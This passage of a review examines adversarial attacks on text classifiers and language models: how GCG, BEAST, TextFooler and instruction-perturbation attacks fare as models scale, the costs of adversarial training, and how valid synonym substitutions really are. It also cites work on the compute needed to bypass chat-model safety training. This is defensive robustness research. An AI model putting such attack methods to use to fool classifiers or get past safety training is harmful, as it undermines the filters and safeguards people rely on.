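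Each model was fine-tuned on six two-label tasks. Spam and IMDB use ordinary emails and film reviews. In Helpful and Harmless, the classifier reads two conversations with an AI assistant and picks the one in which the assistant was more helpful or less harmful. PasswordMatch asks whether two passwords are the same, and WordLength asks which of two words is longer. Before any attack, no model reached 75% on Helpful or Harmless, but every model scored above 85% on the other four tasks.

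The three attacks each append a string to the text. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens for the string, tries some of them, keeps the best, and repeats. RandomToken tries random strings until one works. BEAST builds the string step by step from tokens that a separate small language model proposes.

### Size without adversarial training

The effect of size on undefended models depends on the task. On IMDB, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, in one case, making the model more than 50 times larger raised the success rate. On WordLength, size made no difference.

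In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on an earlier version of the study, co-author Gleave (2024) described these results as "a mess". He reported that the attack success rate on Spam fell from around 90% to 10% over the full range of Pythia sizes, and considered even this fall small for a thousandfold increase in parameters. The rate could still have risen over part of that range, so the conclusion depends heavily on which sizes a researcher compares.

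The GCG attack also ran for five times as many steps on IMDB and Spam as on WordLength, so only the trends within a task are comparable.

The attacker's effort has a more regular effect than size. Let $\rho$ be the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the computation spent on the attack. Howe and colleagues fitted

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b,$$

so multiplying the computation by 10 multiplies the odds of success by $10^a$. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time, which means odds of 1 to 9. With an invented slope of $a = 1$, ten times the computation raises the odds to 10 to 9, a success rate of 53%. With $a = 0.5$, it raises the rate to only 26%.

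Against GCG, larger Pythia models generally had smaller slopes on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless, so extra effort helped the attacker less. Model size hardly affected the slope on PasswordMatch and WordLength. Under BEAST, larger Pythia models had worse slopes on Spam.

Whether larger models are harder to attack also depends on how effort is measured. Larger models always take more computation to attack, but mainly because each search step has to run the larger model. Measured in search steps, larger Pythia models were still harder to attack, whereas attacks on Qwen2.5 took about the same number of steps across model sizes. A spammer who queries someone else's filter doesn't supply the computation to run it, so a larger Qwen2.5 classifier would be little harder for that spammer to fool than a small one.

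*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measured the computation an attack needs to bypass the safety training of Qwen2.5 chat models half the time. As model size increased from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, that computation rose 20-fold for a gradient-based attack but only 2.8-fold for a low-compute attack that uses ready-made templates.

### Adversarial training round by round

Adversarial training started from the fine-tuned classifiers. In each round, Howe and colleagues used 200 training texts to attack the current version of the model and added the altered texts to a pool. They then drew 1,000 examples from the pool and the 20,000 original training texts, trained the model on them and saved a copy for testing.

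Each round trains on 1,000 texts. The number of attacked texts rises by 200 each round, from 200 in the first to 800 in the fourth, and then stays at 800. The rest are ordinary texts, which keep the model from forgetting the original task.

From the fifth round, the pool holds more attacked texts than a round can use. The sampling favours recent texts and those on which the model has a high loss. It averages each text's rank on these two measures, and a text whose average rank is about 140 places higher is twice as likely to be chosen. The model therefore trains mostly on attacks against its recent versions, along with some older attacks.

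The attack also gets stronger during training, increasing from 8 search steps in the early rounds to 64 in the last. Otherwise, the model would soon resist nearly every attack, and training on the new examples would improve it little.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed the same or improved, whereas it fell sharply on IMDB when BERT and RoBERTa were trained on regions around synonyms. The attack here appends a string, which may be easier for a model to resist without becoming less sensitive to the rest of the text.

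A small amount of adversarial training makes attacks much less successful. On Spam, an attack that used 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining computation succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training. After training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Large models did not gain more robustness from each round of adversarial training than small ones. Where the large models started out more robust, they kept their lead, but it did not grow.

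### Fewer attacked examples but more computation

Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total. The total is higher because each round takes more computation in a larger model.

As an invented example, suppose a model with 100 million parameters needs 20 rounds to reach a target, and one with 1 billion needs 5. Each round processes 10 million tokens, counting both the search for attacks and the training, and uses about 6 operations per parameter per token. Both models are pretrained on 300 billion tokens, with the same number of operations per parameter per token.

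| Invented example | 100 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed | 20 | 5 |
| New attacked texts | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Operations | $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Share of pretraining computation | 0.067% | 0.017% |

The larger model needs a quarter as many attacked texts as the smaller one but 2.5 times as much computation. However, its adversarial training adds proportionally less to what its developer has already spent. Which model looks more efficient depends on whether attacked texts, computation or the developer's overall budget is the limiting factor.

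*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) estimated the real relationship from the study's public data, using eight Pythia sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale registered the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes. His measure for each model was the computation needed for GCG's success rate to fall to 10% or less and stay there at the next test, with ordinary accuracy within 2 points of its starting value.

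On Spam, the required computation grows in proportion to $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, while the number of training examples falls as $N^{-0.42}$. A model ten times as large therefore needs about 4 times the computation and 38% of the examples. As a share of pretraining computation, the requirement falls from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The other tasks with usable data gave smaller exponents.

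| Task | Exponent for computation | 95% interval | Extra computation for a model 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42–0.78 | 4.0 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15–0.54 | 2.2 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 | 2.5 times |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19–0.78 | 3.1 times |

The exponents also changed little with the target. On Spam, requiring a success rate of 5% gave 0.58, and allowing 20% gave 0.47.

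The main weakness is that the training procedure changed with model size. To spend similar computation on every model, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest Pythia for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5. The attack increased from 8 steps to 64 over the course of training, regardless of the number of rounds. Small models therefore spent many rounds on weak attacks, which probably inflated the computation they appeared to need and made it seem to grow more slowly with size than it does. The four smallest models all had 60 rounds, but the estimate from those alone is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be conclusive.

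There is also a reason to distrust extrapolation from small models. Suppose the total cost is a sum of parts that grow at different rates, such as

$$B(N) = a_1N^{0.3} + a_2N^{0.9}.$$

The first part can dominate in small models, but the second eventually becomes larger as models grow, and the measured exponent rises from near 0.3 towards 0.9. Canale proves that a single power law fitted to any such sum underestimates the cost of models beyond the fitted range. The Spam data curve upward in this way, though not significantly ($p = 0.06$). When he left the largest model out of the fit, the fit still predicted that model's cost to within the expected error.

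Canale's paper is a single-author preprint, and it reuses the original training runs, so it checks the analysis but doesn't replicate the experiment.

### Attacks that the model did not train on

Developers rarely know which attack a classifier will face. Howe and colleagues tested several ways of changing the attack between training and testing, some in the search method and others in where the adversarial string is placed.

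Adversarial training also protected well against stronger and weaker attacks of the same kind. Models of every size trained against 64 steps of GCG also resisted 128 steps. Training on GCG protected against BEAST, the weaker attack, roughly in proportion to its protection against GCG, and larger models had no advantage.

Training on RandomToken, a weak attack, helped much less against GCG, a strong one. It reduced GCG's success rate against small Pythia models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited even less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models have weaknesses so crude that merely seeing odd strings at the end of a text helps, whereas large models already lack those weaknesses. In Canale's reanalysis, training on RandomToken did not bring GCG's success rate down to 10% at any model size. The lowest rates were 15% to 35%.

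Model size mattered most when the attack string changed position. When the string was inserted 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large Pythia models kept most of their protection on Spam, while the smallest improved slowly or stopped improving. The model size needed to transfer protection depends on the difficulty of the task. At half a billion parameters, both Pythia and Qwen2.5 transferred their protection on Spam, but Qwen2.5 failed to do so on Harmless.

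Adversarial training on appended strings did not reliably protect models of any size when the string came at the start of the text. Howe and colleagues ran this test only once per model because it was expensive. This is the study's most discouraging result for word substitution. A synonym attack differs from an appended string far more than a string at the start differs from one at the end. There is therefore little reason to expect training on appended tokens to protect even the largest of these models against synonyms, and a developer would need to train on substitutions.

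Tamber and colleagues found similar gaps in models that score texts, such as search rankers. Training against one type of attack often failed to protect against others, and resistance to swapped words or tokens did not extend to inserted sentences. Combining several kinds of adversarial training worked better, and could work better than training only on the attack being tested.

### The offence-defence slope

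Both sides can spend more computation, so Howe and colleagues asked how much extra an attacker must spend when the defender trains for longer. For each model, they plotted the computation needed for a 2% chance of fooling it on a single text against the computation spent on adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. If the points lie on a line with slope $s$, then

$$A = cD^{\,s},$$

where $A$ is the attacker's computation, $D$ the defender's and $c$ a constant for that model. Doubling $D$ multiplies $A$ by $2^s$.

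A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the compute used for adversarial training doubles the compute an attack needs. All the measured slopes were below 1, so an attacker can maintain the same success rate with a smaller proportional increase in compute than the defender's. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the training compute would raise the compute needed for an attack by only 41%, and doubling the latter would take four times as much training compute. The slopes were even lower when the attack or the position of the adversarial string differed from training.

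In his 2024 talk, Gleave described the relationship as roughly proportional, so that doubling the training would force the attacker to spend twice as much. The published version is less favourable to the defender on this point.

The slope reflects only growth rates, not the starting amounts of computation, which Gleave said differ by orders of magnitude in the attacker's favour. But the defender trains once, while the attacker needs more computation for each text, so a spam filter that faces millions of attacks spreads its training computation over all of them. A 2% chance of success per text is also a low threshold for an attack. If the earlier relationship between effort and success held with $a = 1$, raising the chance from 2% to 50% would take 49 times as much computation.

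### Extrapolation to larger models

The slope describes a single model that trains for longer, but Howe and colleagues argue that what happens when the model also gets larger matters more in the long run. Relative to pretraining computation, larger models usually took more computation to attack and less to defend. If that continues, they say, attacks will eventually need more computation than defence. Gleave earlier thought that size changes the balance little, since larger models are harder to exploit but also more rewarding targets.

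Canale's exponents give a rough idea of how quickly the balance could shift towards the defender as models grow. An attack with a fixed number of steps takes compute proportional to $N$, because each step runs the model. On Spam, the training compute needed to hold that attack to a 10% success rate grows as $N^{0.60}$, so the ratio of attack compute to defence compute grows as $N^{0.40}$.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that defence takes 100 times as much compute as one attack. Closing that gap would take a model 100,000 times as large, or about 1,200 times as large with the IMDB exponent of 0.35. The extrapolation is very sensitive to the exponent, which can be estimated only roughly from the data and probably looks too low because the training procedure changes.

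In this calculation, the defender gains only because a larger model takes more compute to run, since the number of search steps stays the same. That helps against an attacker who has to run a copy of the classifier, as in the white-box setting. It does not help against an attacker who sends altered texts to a hosted classifier without paying for the computation, which is how many synonym attacks work.

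The trend also rests on models of at most 11.6 billion parameters, one basic form of adversarial training and a known attack. Howe and colleagues point out that methods that alter a model's internal vectors find damaging inputs with less compute than GCG, and could improve the slope for the defender. Attackers may also find methods that need less compute.

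## Prompted large language models as classifiers

A developer can also skip fine-tuning and instruct a large language model to label a text, for example by answering "positive" or "negative". Such a prompted classifier gets no training on the task beyond a few examples in the instruction, so its robustness has to come from pretraining, size and any general training in following instructions.

Testing a prompted model's robustness is harder than testing BERT's. Attacks such as TextFooler need class probabilities, and many commercial interfaces return only words. Queries also cost money, and at the rate TextFooler needed against BERT on IMDB, attacking 1,000 reviews would take more than a million of them. A prompted model can also give an answer that isn't one of the labels, and the tester has to decide how to count it.

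Early tests got around the first two problems by attacking BERT-style models and giving the resulting texts to the prompted model. These transferred attacks understate what a direct attack would achieve. Suppose two equally fragile models, A and B, each misclassify 40% of a large pool of altered texts, and their errors are independent. If a researcher keeps only the texts that fool A, then A gets all of them wrong while B gets 60% right. B looks much more robust only because the researcher selected the texts for fooling A. A direct attack on B would keep changing each text until B made an error. Yoo and Qi's adversarially trained BERT likewise did better on previously altered reviews than under direct attack.

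### How AdvGLUE selects its texts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) made this selection deliberately when they built the AdvGLUE benchmark, described in *Adversarial GLUE*. They altered texts from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. SST-2 covers sentiment, QQP covers whether two questions mean the same, and MNLI, QNLI and RTE cover forms of entailment. The automatic attacks targeted a BERT, a RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models that vote together. The researchers kept only altered texts that fooled all three and had no more than 15% of their words changed. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining text, and the researchers kept it only if at least four workers chose the original label.

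About 90% of the successful attacks failed these filters. On SST-2, TextFooler's success rate was 95.4% before filtering and 9.0% after. The paper's abstract attributes the 90% to changed meanings and confused annotators, but the automatic filters alone removed 60% to 80% of the texts, many because they didn't fool all three models. Using the midpoints of the paper's ranges, I estimate that the automatic filters remove about 70 of every 100 altered texts, human judges reject another 18, and 12 survive.

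Only about a quarter of AdvGLUE's 4,978 test texts are pure word substitutions, made with TextFooler, BERT-Attack or PSO. The others have typos, mixtures of word-level changes, or rewritten or added sentences, and some were written by people. An overall AdvGLUE score is therefore a weak measure of resistance to synonym substitution. The table gives the accuracy of fine-tuned encoders in percent. SMART, like FreeLB, trains on altered vectors.

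| Fine-tuned model | TextFooler texts | BERT-Attack texts | PSO texts | All of AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 42.0 | 45.2 | 45.9 | 33.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.5 | 60.5 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, FreeLB | 52.0 | 52.9 | 51.2 | 50.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, SMART | 62.9 | 65.1 | 62.7 | 53.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 66.7 | 73.5 | 70.4 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa-large | 65.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 | 60.9 |

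Wang, Xu and colleagues trained the BERT and RoBERTa models in this table with new random seeds, so the attacks targeted different models of the same design. The shared design probably lowers the BERT and RoBERTa scores relative to those of ALBERT, DeBERTa and any prompted model.

### ChatGPT in February 2023

In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested the 13 February 2023 version of ChatGPT on AdvGLUE's 576 public development texts. OpenAI didn't yet offer an API for ChatGPT, which made a larger test difficult.

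The paper reports attack success rates, which by its definition should exclude texts a model would have misclassified without the attack. But the figures match plain error rates. On SST-2, for example, 39.9% is 59 errors in 148 texts, and the paper lists random guessing between two labels as 50%. The figures therefore don't separate the effect of the attacks from ordinary mistakes.

The table shows their figures converted to accuracy in percent. BLOOM is an open model with 176 billion parameters, and text-davinci-003 is an earlier OpenAI model that follows instructions. The first DeBERTa was trained on entailment but not fine-tuned for each task. The last column shows the DeBERTa that Wang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned for each task and tested on AdvGLUE's larger hidden test set.

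| Task (development texts) | ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 | BLOOM | DeBERTa, entailment training | DeBERTa, fine-tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (148) | 60.1 | 55.4 | 51.3 | 33.1 | 57.9 |
| QQP (78) | 82.0 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |
| MNLI (121) | 67.8 | 55.4 | 26.4 | 35.5 | 58.4 |
| QNLI (148) | 65.5 | 61.5 | 50.0 | 53.4 | 57.9 |
| RTE (81) | 75.3 | 65.4 | 43.2 | 39.5 | 79.0 |

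ChatGPT was the most accurate model on all five tasks in the original comparison. Its lead over a DeBERTa fine-tuned for the task is much smaller on SST-2, at 2 points, and on RTE DeBERTa is 4 points ahead. The standard error of each ChatGPT figure is 4 to 5 points because there are so few development texts. ChatGPT's advantage is clearer on the other three tasks, but the texts had been chosen to fool encoders.

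Size alone didn't produce a working classifier. BLOOM and GPT-J, an open model with only 6 billion parameters, have identical error rates on all five tasks. That would happen if both gave every text in a task the same label, although a copying error in the paper is also possible.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the hidden test set

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, measured accuracy on AdvGLUE's hidden test texts and on matching unaltered texts. It used three instructions: one that described the task briefly, one that described it in more detail, and one that warned that an adversary might have added typos or replaced words with synonyms. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on unaltered texts, then on attacked ones.

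| Model | Brief instruction | Detailed instruction | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.6 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 74.8 | 88.3 / 78.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1 / 67.4 | 74.2 / 63.2 | 78.5 / 64.1 |

The accuracy of the best model on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard fell from 92.7% on the original texts to 65.8% on the attacked ones. On the attacked texts, GPT-3.5 was about as accurate as that model, despite being much less accurate on the originals, and GPT-4 was about 12 points more accurate.

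Warning the models barely helped. GPT-4's average accuracy on attacked texts rose by only 0.2 points, with a gain of 5 on SST-2 and a loss of 3 on QQP. GPT-3.5 lost 3 points on average. With the warning, it gave an answer outside the permitted labels for 9.8% of attacked texts, compared with 2.1% under the brief instruction. It often said that the sentence was jumbled or unclear. GPT-4 more often called a sentiment "neutral", which wasn't an option. These invalid answers lower the measured accuracy, but they do less harm than a confident wrong label because a developer could send the texts to a human reviewer.

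GPT-3.5 looks worse on the texts altered with synonyms. The table compares, in percent, the attack success rates against the two GPT models with the error rates of the fine-tuned ALBERT.

| Source of the texts | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | ALBERT-xxlarge, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24.9 | 30.3 | 33.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 23.7 | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| PSO | 20.9 | 31.7 | 29.6 |

GPT-3.5 did no better overall than ALBERT, which is far smaller but was trained on each task. If the GPT rates exclude texts the models misclassified even without the attack, the models' total error rates are higher than these rates. GPT-4 did better than both, but very small changes caused some of its errors. In one example, replacing "experienced" with "skilled" changed the sentiment label it gave.

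Memorisation could also make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 look more robust than they are. AdvGLUE's automatic attacks altered texts from GLUE's development set, whose labels are public. Wang, Hu and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's training data may include all of GLUE. A model that has memorised the original sentence and its label might output that label even after a word is changed.

*DecodingTrust* also introduced AdvGLUE++, which extends AdvGLUE with attacks designed for generative models such as Alpaca, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. Alpaca is more like GPT-4 than BERT is, so texts that fool Alpaca should be a harder test for GPT-4 than texts that fool BERT. But they are still transferred attacks, because the search that produced them got no feedback from GPT-4.

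### Changing the instruction instead of the text

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, altered the instruction and left the texts unchanged. They adapted seven attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, to look for one wording that lowers accuracy on a whole set of texts. In one case, TextFooler changed "calculate the answer" to "calculate the address". Five volunteers judged a sample of the altered instructions and found at least 85% acceptable.

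Their measure is the relative loss of accuracy,

$$\text{drop rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the altered instruction}}{\text{accuracy with the original instruction}},$$

so a fall from 90% to 60% gives 0.33. This kind of attack can work with labels alone, because accuracy over many texts shows whether a change has helped even when the model returns no probabilities. It is expensive, however, since finding one altered instruction took about 100 passes through the data on average. Zhu and colleagues considered this too costly for GPT-4 and gave it the instructions they had built against ChatGPT.

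The table shows average drop rates over all the tasks for each model, most of which are classification tasks.

| Model | Parameters | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 0.8B | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 chat | 13B | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna | 13B | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Flan-UL2 | 20B | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT | not published | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4 (transferred attack) | not published | 0.18 | 0.27 |

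Robustness doesn't increase with model size here. Flan-T5-large is the smallest model, yet it loses less accuracy than ChatGPT and far less than Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues think that training on large labelled datasets may explain the results of Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2. If that training included similar tasks, the two models may infer the task from the text even when the instruction is garbled. Vicuna, at the other extreme, averaged only 21% on SST-2 with unaltered instructions, less than half the accuracy of guessing, so it evidently followed the instruction poorly even before any attack.

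To compare sizes more fairly, they tested Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on SST-2 and on judging whether sentences are grammatical. The largest was usually the most accurate with unaltered instructions, but a smaller one sometimes did better under attack. In the main text, they describe larger models as typically more robust. In the appendix, they report no clear correlation between size and robustness across all the models, which fits the evidence better.

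Including three examples in the instruction helped more consistently than using a larger model. It lowered the average drop rate across all models and attacks from about 0.33 to 0.21.

### Direct and transferred attacks compared

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much instructions altered to attack one model reduce another model's performance. Each cell below gives the drop rate under TextFooler, then BERT-Attack.

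| Model under test | Direct attack | Built against Flan-T5 | Built against Flan-UL2 | Built against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.11 / 0.18 | 0.11 / 0.15 | – |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.20 / 0.21 | – | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.05 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.11 | – | 0.03 / 0.08 |

Transferred attacks did 20% to 70% of the damage of direct ones, even though the researchers had picked the instructions that did the most damage to the original target. With TextFooler, a direct attack on ChatGPT caused about three times the loss of one transferred from Flan-T5. The ratio could differ for synonym substitutions in the text being classified, but it is safest to treat the AdvGLUE results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only as an upper limit on their accuracy under a direct attack.

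The same gap undermines GPT-4's apparent lead over ChatGPT in PromptRobust, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4's drop rates of 0.18 and 0.27 come from instructions built against ChatGPT. Similar transferred attacks produced drop rates of only 0.03 to 0.08 on Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2. OpenAI's two models may share weaknesses that make attacks transfer between them more easily.

Altered instructions are also a different threat from altered texts. The developer of a spam filter writes the instruction, while the spammer controls only the email. Zhu and colleagues altered instructions mainly to imitate mistakes that ordinary users make. A model can also fail such a test because the altered instruction no longer makes clear which labels to give. When Zhu and colleagues combined AdvGLUE texts with instructions altered by TextFooler, GPT-4's accuracy on SST-2 was 2.0%. Guessing would score about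 50%, so GPT-4 probably gave few usable labels.

The choice of instructions, even among reasonable ones, can change which model looks better. In PromptRobust, GPT-4 averaged 66.9% on AdvGLUE's development texts with unaltered instructions, lower than the 70.2% ChatGPT averaged on the same 576 texts in the earlier test by Wang, Hu and colleagues. But in *DecodingTrust*, which gave both models the same instructions, GPT-4 was 11 points ahead of GPT-3.5. Differences of a few points between papers therefore don't show which prompted model is more robust.

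### BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5 in 2025

In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) reported a 0% attack success rate against both RoBERTa and Flan-T5, while TextFooler succeeded against BERT 93.75% of the time. They used the base versions of all three models, which have 110 to 250 million parameters, so the comparison doesn't cover very large models.

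The results don't support a ranking of the models. BERT classified 48 of 100 texts correctly, and TextFooler changed 45 of those answers. RoBERTa classified only seven of 20 texts correctly, and none of the attacks on those seven succeeded. The paper's summary gives RoBERTa's accuracy as 20% instead of 35%, which would mean only four texts were attacked. An attack with a true success rate of 35% would fail on all seven texts about 5% of the time. With four texts, an attack with a true success rate of 53% would fail on all of them equally often.

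The models also faced different attacks. RoBERTa faced only BERT-Attack and Flan-T5 only TextFooler, while BERT faced both.

More importantly, the classifiers weren't working before the attack. BERT scored 48% on SST-2, which is no better than guessing, whereas a fine-tuned BERT scores above 90%. This suggests that Gidatkar and colleagues attacked a BERT whose output layer had never been trained on the task. RoBERTa and Flan-T5 both scored 35%, which is what a classifier would score by giving all 20 texts the same label if that label was right for 7 of them. Such a classifier would be useless, but its attack success rate would be 0%, because it ignores the text and so no synonym can change its answer.

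Gidatkar and colleagues also don't state whether their attacks changed the instruction or the text to be classified. They used PromptBench, a toolkit from Zhu's group that can attack instructions. They name SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, as the data for RoBERTa and part of the Flan-T5 work, but the inputs averaged about 9 words in every test, much shorter than a typical SQuAD passage.

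The paper also treats the 240 queries per attack on RoBERTa as the computation the model needs to be robust. Those queries measure the attacker's effort, and a classifier needs no extra computation to label a text just because it is hard to fool. Yoo and Qi's larger test, in which TextFooler nearly always fooled a fine-tuned RoBERTa on IMDB, is much better evidence about that model.

### Newer models and step-by-step reasoning

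The ChatGPT, DecodingTrust and PromptRobust tests all date from 2023, and their newest models are GPT-4 and Llama 2. The later work described above uses other models but addresses a different question. The 2025 attacks on multiple-choice questions included Llama 3.2, but with changes chosen to hurt some models more than others. The 2026 PivotAttack tests used Qwen2.5, but only after fine-tuning. PivotAttack does show that a direct attack can work with only the final label and at most 100 queries per text, so the lack of probabilities is no reason to test a prompted model only with texts built against BERT.

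How well GPT-4's successors would withstand such an attack is an open question. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on AdvGLUE, so further gains are plausible. But that comparison used texts transferred from attacks on other models, and OpenAI changed more than size between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

It is also unclear whether step-by-step reasoning would help. Zhu and colleagues left out chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. A model that first states what a review praises and criticises might rely less on any single word. But if it misreads a replaced word early on, the error could carry through all the later steps. A useful test would attack the same model directly with and without reasoning, using the same texts, candidate sets and query limit, and include a fine-tuned encoder for comparison.

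## Rescoring the attacks when meaning must be preserved

In an entailment example from Jin and colleagues, TextFooler changed "The child is at the beach" to "The youngster is at the shore". BERT changed its answer although the two sentences mean the same, so it made a real mistake. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of worse substitutions. For the premise "Do not talk.", BAE changed the hypothesis "Don't speak until they all leave" to "please speak until they all leave". A GPT-2 model switched its answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", which is correct for the new sentence. In another example, TextFooler altered a story about a brewer's profits until it read "Bassi blackbird Heineken seconded a 4.5 percent dip in keys winnings", and an OPT model labelled it sports. A reader could still guess that the story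 is about business, but would also notice that something is wrong with it.

The usual attack success rate counts all three as successes. The second shouldn't count, because the correct label changed. The third should count if an attack must preserve only the label, but not if it must also preserve the meaning. An attack can garble a text without changing its correct label, so more altered texts keep their label than their meaning. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, makes this point about its own human checks, which cover only the label.

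### What human judges thought of the altered texts

Jin and colleagues asked two native English speakers to judge 100 film-review sentences altered to fool the LSTM and 100 SNLI sentences altered to fool BERT. The judges first rated the grammar of the altered sentences and the originals, shuffled together. The altered sentences scored slightly lower, 4.01 out of 5 compared with 4.22 on film reviews and 4.27 compared with 4.50 on SNLI. The judges then labelled the sentences, and the labels for the two versions agreed for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI sentences. Finally, they compared each altered sentence with its original and rated the pair similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The ratings averaged 0.91 on film reviews and 0.86 on SNLI. No one judged the film reviews altered to fool BERT, in which TextFooler had to change more words.

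Long texts seem more likely to keep their label when words are substituted. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduced the gradient-guided method that Yang and colleagues later adapted for T5, OPT and Llama. In its human evaluation, crowd workers labelled 100 altered IMDB reviews and their originals, and their accuracy was only 2% lower on the altered ones. A whole review usually contains many clues to its sentiment, so changing a few words seldom hides it.

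Raman and colleagues got a less favourable result on BoolQ, where the answer may depend on one detail of a passage. They showed machine learning graduate students 250 inputs. About a third were originals, and the rest were altered texts that TextFooler had used to fool the classifier combining MVP with adversarial training. The students answered 85% of the original questions correctly and 74% of the altered ones. Their average confidence was 90% on the originals and 75% on the altered texts. The students suspected tampering in 29% of the altered texts and 6% of the originals.

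With so few inputs, the 11-point drop is only about two standard errors. If the drop is real, the attack made roughly one in eight answerable questions unanswerable. TextFooler's success rate against this classifier was 34%, and removing one success in eight would lower it to about 30%. Raman and colleagues conclude that MVP is more robust than its scores suggest. The same is probably true of ordinary fine-tuning, but they didn't collect human answers for texts that fooled it.

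### The estimate that 96% to 99% of attacks are invalid

Morris and colleagues criticised studies that ask people only how "similar" two texts are. They proposed asking whether the changes preserve the meaning, and accepting an altered text only if the average answer is at least "agree". Hauser and colleagues adapted this idea to single substitutions. For each of four attacks on BERT, they took 100 pairs of original and replacement words shown alone, and another 100 pairs shown in an 11-word stretch of text. Crowd workers rated from 1 to 7 whether the replacement preserved the meaning.

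The table gives the results for the substitutions shown in context. A rating of 5 means "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Average rating | Rated above 5, % | Estimated share of successful attacks that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24 | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13 | slightly below 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7 | below 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3 | about 1% |

The last column is a calculation, because nobody rated whole texts. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every one of its substitutions is. If $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words and $q$ is the share of substitutions that people accept, then

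$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^{\,i}.$$

For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, so an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time, one that changes two words 6% of the time, and one that changes three words about 1% of the time. Most attacks change three or more words. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training texts, only 11% of the altered news articles and 26% of the altered Yelp reviews differed from the original by one or two words.

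The formula assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, since people are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. But acceptable substitutions may cluster in certain texts. Suppose people would accept 48% of the substitutions in half the texts and none in the other half. The average would still be 24%, but 11.5% of two-word attacks would be valid instead of 5.8%. The true share could therefore be well above 4% but still small.

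Much of the disagreement with Jin and colleagues comes from what workers were asked and how they were shown the text. Hauser and colleagues highlighted the changed word, and they suspect that people comparing two long, nearly identical texts don't look closely at the differences. They also added an example to explain the task, because many workers in their first trial agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning.

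The two results are compatible because a review can lose part of its meaning and remain negative, so an attack may be invalid by Hauser and colleagues' standard and still expose a classification error. This means the 96% to 99% figure can't be used to scale down an attack success rate.

### Why the automatic filters miss bad replacements

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked the replacements against WordNet instead of asking people. WordNet lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and "commend" is a synonym in that sense. "Urge" is a synonym only in another sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. PWWS pools the synonyms of all senses, so it may choose either "commend" or "urge".

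Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements in news articles that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. Only about 20% matched the sense of the original word. Another 75% were synonyms of the original word in a different sense, and about 4% were other forms of the same word, such as a verb turned into a noun. These figures depend on software that predicts each word's sense, and a wrong prediction can cause a good synonym to be counted as a mismatch. Still, the 20% is close to Hauser and colleagues' results for PWWS, where people accepted 21% of the word pairs without context and 13% with it.

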